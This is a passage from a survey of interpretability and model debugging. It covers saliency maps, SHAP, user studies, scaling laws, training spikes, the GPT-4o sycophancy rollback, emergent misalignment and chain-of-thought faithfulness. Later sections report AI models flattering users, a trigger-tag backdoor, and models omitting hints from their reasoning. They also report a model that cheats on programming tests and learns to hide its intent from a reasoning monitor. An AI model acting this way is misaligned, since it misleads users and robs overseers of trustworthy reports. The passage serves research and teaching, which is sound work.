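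Zech and colleagues then chose subsets of the X-rays so that pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. The model's score rose on new X-rays from those two hospitals but did not improve on X-rays from Indiana. As with the asthma rule in the earlier pneumonia study, the fault raised the score on held-out data from the same hospitals.

### Saliency maps

In 2013 Karen Simonyan and colleagues proposed explaining an image classifier with backpropagation, the calculation that already trains it. A saliency map shows the rate at which the score S for one class changes with each pixel x_i:

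E_i = ∂S/∂x_i

In a saliency map, brighter pixels have larger gradients, usually regardless of sign. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) notes that for a linear model, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of coefficients. In a deep network, the gradient differs from picture to picture and describes only the effect of very small changes to that picture.

The gradient can therefore miss inputs that matter. Suppose that a model adds two inputs but never returns more than 1, so f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), and that both inputs are 1. A small change in either has no effect, so both gradients are zero, although setting both inputs to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x̄, such as a black image, to the actual input:

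IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_i dα

With a baseline of zero, each gradient in the example is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so each input gets 0.5. The two shares add up to the total change in the output.

Several other variants produce cleaner maps, which a practitioner can easily mistake for more faithful ones. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of an image. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network. Grad-CAM uses the last layer that retains information about position, so it highlights regions instead of pixels.

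### LIME and Shapley values

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, doesn't need gradients and works on any model that the user can run:

1. Make many altered copies of one input, for instance by greying out patches of a photograph.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a small linear model to the outputs and report its largest coefficients.

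To test LIME, its developers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its predictions to 27 students. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations clearly succeeded, though snow is a cue that people can easily see and name.

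Shapley values come from a 1953 method by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. Suppose that a model's output is 0 with neither of two inputs, 10 with the first alone, 20 with the second alone and 50 with both. The method adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

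| Order | Added by the first input | Added by the second input |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 10 | 40 |
| Second, then first | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

For n inputs, the share of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v is the output with only those inputs present. With 30 inputs, there are over 500 million such sets for each input, so software usually approximates the result.

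The shares of 20 and 30 don't show how the two inputs interact. Together, the inputs add 20 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method gives half of this extra amount to each. Another model, with outputs of 0, 20, 30 and 50, has no such interaction but produces the same shares. Removing the first input lowers the output by 30 in the first model and by 20 in the second.

"Removing" an input is also a problem because most models need a value for every input. The software therefore substitutes other values, which often creates impossible cases, as partial dependence does. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building a classifier that used race to classify real defendants but switched to a harmless variable when it detected the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate. The resulting explanations mostly failed to show that the classifier used race.

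People also use these methods for purposes they weren't designed for. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) reports that the SHAP package and InterpretML, another popular tool, rank inputs by the average size of their shares across the data. An input that adds 5 to the prediction for half the patients and subtracts 5 for the rest gets the same rank as one that adds 5 for everybody.

### Randomising the weights

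Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues asked whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. A network with random weights has lost what it learned about birds, so a faithful map of a bird picture should change:

| Method | Map after randomising the weights |
|---|---|
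| Gradient, Grad-CAM | Changed substantially |
| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Still looked like the bird, but with scrambled signs |

In a second test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned no connection between digits and their labels. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. Integrated gradients and gradient times input both multiply by the input, so the outline of the picture shows through even when the gradient is meaningless.

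*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged the test, finding that its outcome depends on the task and the data. When a picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right one, and its map clearly differed from that of a random network. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some tasks. Passing is also only weak evidence in a method's favor, since a map can depend on the weights and still mislead. Researchers still use the test as a minimum standard, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) did for a new image model.

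### Planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues compared 15 explanation methods on faults they had planted. The results were encouraging for birds and dogs on false backgrounds. For most methods, the map of a picture closely resembled the map of its background alone, so the methods did highlight the scenery.

The maps were much less useful for detecting wrong labels. The researchers compared maps of the same picture from two networks, one trained with the picture's correct label and the other with a wrong one. They used a similarity scale where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. The maps scored between 0.73 and 0.99, so someone looking at them would have had little reason to suspect the label.

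Next, 54 people played the part of quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and one kind of map, then rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". These are the median ratings:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| False backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
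| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The participants rejected the model with wrong labels most firmly, although the maps reveal almost nothing about that fault. Most said they rejected it because it named the wrong breeds. For the model with false backgrounds, most said that the map did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the model. People may rely less on predictions when they can't judge whether they are correct, as most people can't with an X-ray.

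### Cues that nobody mentioned

In the wolf experiment and the tests with planted backgrounds, the researchers already knew about the cues. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case in which the cue is unknown. Their networks estimated age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. The team added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

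The researchers tested whether each network relied on its cue by adding the cue to images that the network had put in another class. They called a network spurious if the cue switched more than 85% of these images to the marked class, and sound if it switched fewer than 10%.

For the hand X-rays with a tag, heat maps from the spurious network had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to a perfect map of the tag, depending on the method. But heat maps from the sound network, which did not rely on the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61. A practitioner who looked only at the map could easily have concluded that the sound network relied on the tag. All the methods performed poorly on the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

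In the accompanying study, 200 people judged dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a model before. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, and others saw the training examples that had most influenced a prediction. A third group saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes. A control group saw only predictions. The researchers warned half the participants about possible spurious cues:

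| Median rating out of 5 | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who were warned and shown TCAV explanations rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, explanations still lowered its rating from 4 to 3. But a rating of 3 means undecided, and participants who saw influential training examples gave the sound model the same rating.

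Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see. For each of three cues in pictures of simple shapes, they trained 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 that did not, then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart from their explanations alone. The classifier was right about new networks 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps and 80% to 89% with influential training examples, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even on images that did not contain the cue.

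This is good evidence that the explanations contain traces of the fault. It doesn't yet give practitioners a detector, because the classifier had learned from dozens of networks with that same fault, and a practitioner with one suspect model doesn't have such a collection.

### How people used the tools

Data scientists have also had trouble with explanations of models trained on ordinary tables. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted income, using either SHAP or InterpretML's additive models, and surveyed another 197. The researchers had planted common faults in the data. For instance, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, as though someone had filled in missing values, and this created a spike at 38 in the model's predictions.

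Kaur and colleagues concluded that data scientists often misused and overtrusted interpretability tools, and that few could accurately describe what the plots showed. The problem was not limited to post hoc explanations, because the additive models are interpretable by design. Anyone can see a spike at age 38 in a plot, but the user has to suspect a problem with the data rather than invent a reason why 38-year-olds earn more.

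Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that even a simple formula can distract people. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. Some saw its coefficients and others saw a black box, and the model used either two or eight variables, but every version gave the same predictions for the test apartments.

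People who saw the coefficients of the two-variable model were best at guessing its predictions. But they were no more inclined to follow the model when it was right, and seeing the coefficients made them worse at correcting it when it was badly wrong. The model's serious errors were on apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which it priced too high. When the researchers pointed out that these apartments were unusual, the disadvantage almost disappeared. People also corrected errors better when they made their own estimate before seeing the model. The coefficients had probably distracted people from the apartment. Practitioners may cope better than the public did, but being able to simulate a model doesn't guarantee that people will notice its faults.

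For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people at 20 companies, most of them data scientists or engineers. Many had tried LIME or SHAP but felt uneasy about them. One called LIME "just highly volatile" because its results changed with the random seed and the choice of features. SHAP gave him consistent results, but he still regarded them as estimates.

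They usually checked a model by collecting cases for which they knew what it should do, often with help from "breakers", people such as doctors, business analysts or auditors who know the subject but not necessarily machine learning. They also looked for odd cases and compared new models with old ones. One consultant found the fifth or sixth most important variable more informative than the first, which was usually obvious. When a model in use went wrong, the hardest part was often telling whether the fault lay in the model or in the data supply around it. An explanation of the model can't settle that, which is consistent with Sculley's account of technical debt.

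### Explanations or behavioural tests

Defenders of post hoc explanations can reply that in many of these tests, people had no particular question to answer. Based on the 2022 tests, Adebayo and colleagues recommended a narrower use. They advised practitioners who suspect a visible cue to choose inputs that contain it and explain the output for the class it might favour, and TCAV users to test the suspected concept by name. Zech's team used heat maps in roughly this way. They already suspected that their network recognised the hospital, and the maps highlighted metal markers that technicians place at the edge of an X-ray.

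In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) argues that practitioners don't need explanations to trust or debug a model. He defines trust as confidence that a model will meet a stated requirement, such as a certain accuracy on a certain group of patients. Such a requirement concerns only what the model does, so anyone who can run the model on suitable data can check it, even if the model is a black box. Shen adds that people must test a complicated model even after reading it, just as engineers test a program after reading its code and regulators require trials of a drug whose chemistry they understand. He treats bugs as unwanted outputs, which people can find by running the model and fix by changing the data, the objective or the design.

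The first part of Shen's argument follows almost directly from his definition. He admits that the testing can take enormous effort. It also needs data from the conditions in which people will use the model, and the Pittsburgh pneumonia researchers had none for asthmatics treated at home. Shen accepts that understanding a model helps most when data are scarce or when nobody has stated the requirement precisely. In his example, an image classifier was found to recognise chocolate sauce by the spoons in the picture. Knowing this, one can predict that the classifier will fail on spoons without sauce and sauce without spoons before anyone collects such pictures.

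The two approaches work well together. Few people would think to paste a source tag onto a picture of a car unless a heat map had highlighted the tag. But the map alone was weak evidence, because maps often highlight tags that a model doesn't use. Running the model on the altered picture confirmed that it used the tag. Adebayo and colleagues used the same kind of test in 2022 to decide which of their networks were spurious. Practitioners can use explanations to think of possible faults, but should confirm them by changing the input and running the model.

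### Later theory and user studies

In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some popular explanations can be no better than guessing for certain questions about a model. Their theorem covers methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients, whose shares always add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. An example with a single input shows the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and compare two models:

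| | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Share of the input | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| f = 4x − 3x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |

The input gets a share of 1 in both models because it accounts for the whole change from the baseline. But raising it slightly increases the first model's output and lowers the second's. A loan applicant who took a positive share as advice to raise that input would be wrong about the second model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model repeatedly to answer it, which here means setting the input to 1.1. This supports Shen's view for questions that a practitioner can state this precisely.

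Recent studies of doctors also give little evidence that explanations protect people from a model's mistakes. In December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues reported a trial in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with breathing problems. Their accuracy was 73% without help. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heat maps to explain the advice reduced the loss only to 9.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

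In 2024 Drew Prinster and colleagues tested 220 physicians on chest X-rays, with advice that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the suspicious area marked on the image, while others saw comparisons with past cases:

| Physicians' accuracy | Area marked | Past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Marking the area mostly made good advice more persuasive, and neither kind of explanation stopped most physicians from following bad advice. Also in 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in which people made decisions with AI help, and found no significant evidence that explanations improved the results. These participants mostly used models rather than built them, so the findings only partly apply to debugging.

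*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 23 data scientists. Novices used interpretability tools out of curiosity, while experts were more cautious and more concerned with saving time.

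## Training runs too large to follow, 2020 to 2026

The researchers who planted faults in image classifiers had trained those classifiers themselves, so they knew what was in the data and could retrain a network to check a suspicion. Most people who work with large language models don't know what is in the training data and can't retrain the model. In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that could do many tasks without further training. Researchers now use the term "foundation model" for a large model like this, which one team trains on broad data and many other people adapt.

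The practitioner's job has therefore split in two. A few well-funded teams build foundation models, and many more users adapt them by writing instructions or by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples. Someone who builds a hospital's chatbot this way is responsible for a model that another organisation trained.

### Builders and users

Zhang, Roller and colleagues wrote in *OPT* (2022) that only a few well-resourced laboratories had full access to large language models, while the public could at most pay to send them questions. The team, at Meta, trained OPT-175B to roughly match GPT-3 so that outside researchers could study its weights.

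Several companies now publish their models' weights, but they rarely publish everything that went into them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes an exception. The institute released six language models with 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training logs and 380 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

Users can't tell from a model's weights alone why it learned what it did. An analyst puzzled by the coefficient on vaccination in Lipton's flu model could find out who had been vaccinated. But Sarkar points out that companies may withhold or even destroy training data to protect privacy, security or intellectual property. Without that data, users can't know whether a good answer comes from reasoning or repeats text the model was trained on.

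### Data that nobody can read

Even the builders of language models don't know their data as Longley knew his 16 rows of economic figures. GPT-3's training data came to nearly 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sarkar assumed two tokens per word, which makes about 245 billion words. Someone who reads 350 words a minute for eight hours gets through 168,000 words a day, so 1,000 people would need nearly four years to read them all.

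*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that its largest model was trained on 33 trillion tokens. On Sarkar's assumptions, 1,000 people reading every day would need about 270 years to get through them. English text usually has fewer than two tokens per word, so the actual time may well be longer.

Faults in unread data can go unnoticed for years. The ImageNet collection of 14 million photographs included racist and homophobic labels on pictures of real people, and thousands of researchers trained models on it before a study drew attention to the labels. Sarkar estimated that 50 people, spending 30 seconds on each label, could check all of ImageNet in nearly 300 days.

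Much of the newer training data had no human author. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's training tokens are synthetic, including other language models' solutions to some 250 million mathematics problems. The builders did not check those solutions against correct answers or run the synthetic code. They argue that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, so a few errors are ordinary noise and strict filtering would discard useful variety.

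The K2-Horizon team wrote a small program that displays random documents from their data, and used it to find many faults in their data pipelines. Sampling works well for common faults. If a fault affects one document in 100, someone who reads 500 documents has a 99% chance of seeing it. If it affects one in 100,000, the chance is about 0.5%, even though the 7.75 billion web documents that the team labelled by topic and quality would contain about 77,500 cases.

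### What scaling laws predict

Builders can very accurately forecast one result of a training run, the model's loss in pre-training. Pre-training is the main stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39.

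A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls smoothly as both increase. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted this version:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The formula gives these predictions for two DeepMind models that took similar amounts of computing:

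| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 |

After training Gopher, DeepMind fitted a scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The law implied that a smaller model trained on more data would do better than Gopher, so DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on most tests. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues could not reproduce the law's published constants, but their corrected constants also predicted that Chinchilla would do better. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

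The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a skill that matters for a small share of tokens hardly affects it. Scoring adds another difficulty. Suppose that a model earns a point only if it gets ten tokens in a row right, and that its errors are independent:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

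When a test gives credit only for a fully correct answer, steady progress on single tokens can look like the sudden arrival of an ability. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many reports of abilities "emerging" in larger models came from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring. A builder who knows only the forecast loss still can't predict when the model will pass a particular test.

Average performance is easier to predict. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* examined checkpoints of the OPT models and found that perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) strongly predicted their performance on 74 multiple-choice tasks. Zhang and colleagues found three tasks on which scores changed unpredictably with model size, but those tasks had only 56, 104 and 277 test questions. With 56 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 7 percentage points,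 so some of the unpredictability was probably noise.

At one checkpoint, the score of K2-Horizon's 3.7-billion-parameter model fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and by about 15 on school arithmetic problems. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint. Noise is a less likely explanation for these drops. The training loss did not spike, so an engineer who watched only the loss would have missed them.

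Small trial runs can also mislead. The K2-Horizon team tried three mixtures of training data on models with 1.5 billion parameters, then used scaling laws to predict benchmark scores at 32 billion parameters. The mixture that had done best in the trials had the worst predicted scores. The predicted gap between the best and worst mixtures was only about two points, but the forecast changed the team's choice.

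### Steering by restart

A forecast of the final loss also depends on the run finishing. Zhang and colleagues trained OPT-175B on 992 graphics processors, and hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. According to *OPT-175B*, a page of engineering notes, the job was running only 52% to 59% of the time.

The loss also diverged, meaning that it rose and did not come back down. The engineers had planned to raise the learning rate briefly and then lower it in a straight line, but when the loss diverged they returned to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate and tried again. They learned to pick checkpoints after which the activations in the last layer would shrink rather than keep growing. They also tried a simpler optimiser, but switched back when progress stalled. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the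 release of the team's daily logbook, so outsiders can read about these decisions.

Google had similar trouble in 2022 with PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the loss spiked more than 20 times, and that each time the engineers rewound the run and skipped several hundred batches of data. *COPUS* (2026) adds that they went back to about 100 steps before the spike. Replaying the same batch did not reliably reproduce the spike, so the engineers suspected a rare combination of certain data and a certain optimiser state, rather than bad data alone.

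A loss can spike without any unusual data. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a model that has just two weights and outputs their product. Suppose that the correct output is always 0, the weights start at 5 and 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.05. Gradient descent on the squared error then gives:

| Step | First weight | Second weight | Squared error |
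|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4.98 | 0.22 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 4.90 | 0.49 | 5.67 |
| 6 | 4.57 | 0.88 | 16.20 |
| 8 | 3.83 | 0.74 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 12 | 3.57 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Because the first weight is large, each correction to the second weight overshoots, making it swing between positive and negative values. The swings grow until they pull the first weight down far enough, then die away. Nobody knows whether the spikes in large runs have this cause. "Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems" lists the question as an open problem.

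Since 2022, software has taken over much of the work of monitoring and restarting runs. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a system that skips the update when it detects a spike and puts the data back into a later batch. The program that monitored *K2-V2* (2025), K2-Horizon's predecessor, restarted the run automatically and messaged the engineers. Some runs have also become much smoother. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a single spike in its whole run, after its engineers used detailed monitoring to find and fix the causes of instability.

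Other runs are still difficult. During pre-training, K2-Horizon's largest model was rolled back beyond its latest checkpoint 40 times. In one episode the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and most attempts to continue from the latest checkpoint failed at nearly the same step. Going back about 3,500 steps got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared soon after. The monitor resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times before a deeper rollback got the run through. The team had set no limit on these retries because repeated failure at one step is a sign that an engineer should step in.

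DeepSeek's engineers found that rollbacks did not stop spikes from recurring. They traced the spikes to extreme values in layers that send each token to a few of many small subnetworks. Using slightly older weights to choose the subnetworks helped, as did capping the extreme values. The engineers call the reasons these changes work an "open question". Rahimi made much the same complaint about batch normalisation in 2017. Builders now recover from spikes faster and prevent more of them, but still can't fully explain them.

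### The GPT-4o update

Pre-training produces a model that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, builders fine-tune it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model many people used through its chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model had supported delusions.

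The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Invented numbers show how little it might take:

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.80 | 0.60 |
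| Reward from user ratings | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total with 30% weight on ratings | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Total with 40% weight on ratings | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Moving a tenth of the weight reverses the order, so training would begin to favour flattery, even though neither reward has changed and the main one still has more weight.

In OpenAI's checks, the update generally scored well on standard sets of test questions, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the positive results and launched the update.

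The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had trained the model to improve, which is similar to scoring a regression on its own training data. The testers were more like the analyst with five points, who noticed two odd readings without planning a test for them.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed GPT-4o's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block releases over behaviour problems even when the scores look good. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users had to discover the change from the model's answers.

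OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The account doesn't report retraining the model with one change removed at a time, which would have given much stronger evidence about the cause. Outsiders couldn't run that experiment because they had neither the weights nor the reward signals.

### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Users can change a model's habits by accident too. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a request for coding help with insecure code and didn't mention the security hole. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, as a business might, and never had access to the weights.

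The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests of the same kind. The researchers also asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another language model grade the answers. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The researchers had picked the eight questions partly because they drew striking answers, and the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions fixed in advance.

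Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The teaching examples contained the same insecure answers and differed only in the requests, so the code alone can't explain the effect. The model seems to have learned something broader from examples in which an assistant harms an unsuspecting user, and later work found internal features linked to this.

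The researchers found the effect by accident. A user who wanted a coding assistant would probably test it on code and not ask it what it would do as ruler of the world. Another of their experiments shows that even broad testing can fail. They trained a model to write insecure code when the request contained a particular tag, and secure code otherwise. With the tag, the model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about half the time. Without it, the rate was below 0.1%, so a tester who didn't know about the tag and read 100 answers would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing a misaligned one.

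### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can easily take this text as an explanation. It is more plausibly one than the commentary in Lipton's example, which came from a second model trained to imitate what humans said about another model's moves, because a language model's answer can depend on the steps it has already written. But the answer can also depend on things the model never writes down, and training it to answer correctly doesn't force it to list them.

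In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a language model's answers depended on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. The answer often changed on some tasks but hardly ever on others. When an answer stayed the same after steps were cut, the model hadn't needed those steps to reach it.

Researchers also test models' explanations by introducing a known influence on their answers. Also in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. The researchers read 426 explanations for these wrong answers, and only one mentioned the pattern. The others gave plausible arguments for the wrong option.

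Models trained specifically to reason do better, but their reasoning is still not a reliable account of how they reach their answers. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into multiple-choice questions, for example by stating that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in just 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. A practitioner can therefore treat a mention of a suspicious influence as a good lead to check, but can learn very little from its absence.

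A model's written reasoning can help to catch misconduct even when it is incomplete, particularly on tasks too hard for the model to do without writing the steps down. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks, for instance by making the tests stop early instead of fixing the code. A second model that read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions. The researchers then tried penalising the first model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it, so its reasoning looked better but explained less of what it did. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, meaning that written reasoning had become less useful for spotting misconduct.

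## Reading a network's internal computations, 2020 to 2026

A language model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer, but software can record the full computation that produced the answer. Software can also change the value of any unit in the network and show how the output changes. Mechanistic interpretability is research that uses these records and experiments, along with the network's weights, to work out the algorithms a trained network runs.

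A complete record of a network's computations does not by itself explain them, as Lillicrap and Kording pointed out about networks that recognise objects. People also need parts they can interpret, like the terms of a small regression. Researchers first used neurons, their name for a network's hidden units, as these parts. Around 2023 many of them switched to features that a second network extracts, and in 2026 several groups argued for returning to neurons.

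### Neurons and circuits

In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI set out the approach in an essay called "Zoom In". They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier built by Google researchers in 2014. To find out what a neuron detected, they looked at the photographs that made it most active and generated artificial images by adjusting pixels to maximize its activity. Then they read the weights between neurons they thought they understood. They called a group of connected neurons a circuit.

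In one circuit, a neuron that detects cars gets its main inputs from three neurons in the previous layer, which respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows raise the car neuron's activity if they are near the top of the area it covers and lower it if they are near the bottom, while wheels do the opposite. A person can read the weights as a rule that a car has windows above and wheels below, although nobody wrote the rule or chose its variables.

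Other neurons were harder to interpret. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it seems to have several unrelated meanings. In the layer after the car detector, the car signal seemed to spread across neurons that mostly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues suspected that the network saved space by using the same neurons for both cars and dogs, and called this superposition.

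### Five features in two units

A network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts if each neuron stood for one, as the blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains. It could represent more if each concept had its own combination of neurons. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training can produce this arrangement in tiny networks. One of their networks stored five features, or properties of the input, in two units, like the five corners of a pentagon. With invented names, the units would have these values:

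| Feature present | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Car | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Tree | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Boat | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Bread | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To check for a car, the network multiplies the two values by 0.31 and 0.95 and adds the results. A car gives 1, a cat or a tree gives 0.31, and a boat or bread gives −0.81. If the network then subtracts 0.31 and sets negative numbers to zero, only a car gives a result above zero. The same calculation works for the other four features, using the numbers in their rows of the table.

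The scheme fails when certain features occur together. A cat and a tree give the units values of 0.19 and 0.59, the same values as a car at 62% strength, so the network detects a faint car and misses both the cat and the tree. But if each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, two or more occur together in only about 0.1% of them, so the network can represent three extra features with few such errors. If each occurred in half the inputs, they would overlap 81% of the time and the scheme would be useless. Superposition therefore suits rare features, and most things people write about or photograph are rare.

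The first unit is hard to interpret alone, because a value of 0.31 could mean a car, bread or a faint cat. Reading the features requires the values of both units and the directions in the table. In a real network, nobody knows the directions or how many there are. There may be a great many, because large networks have room for many more directions that overlap only slightly. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon.

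### Sparse autoencoders

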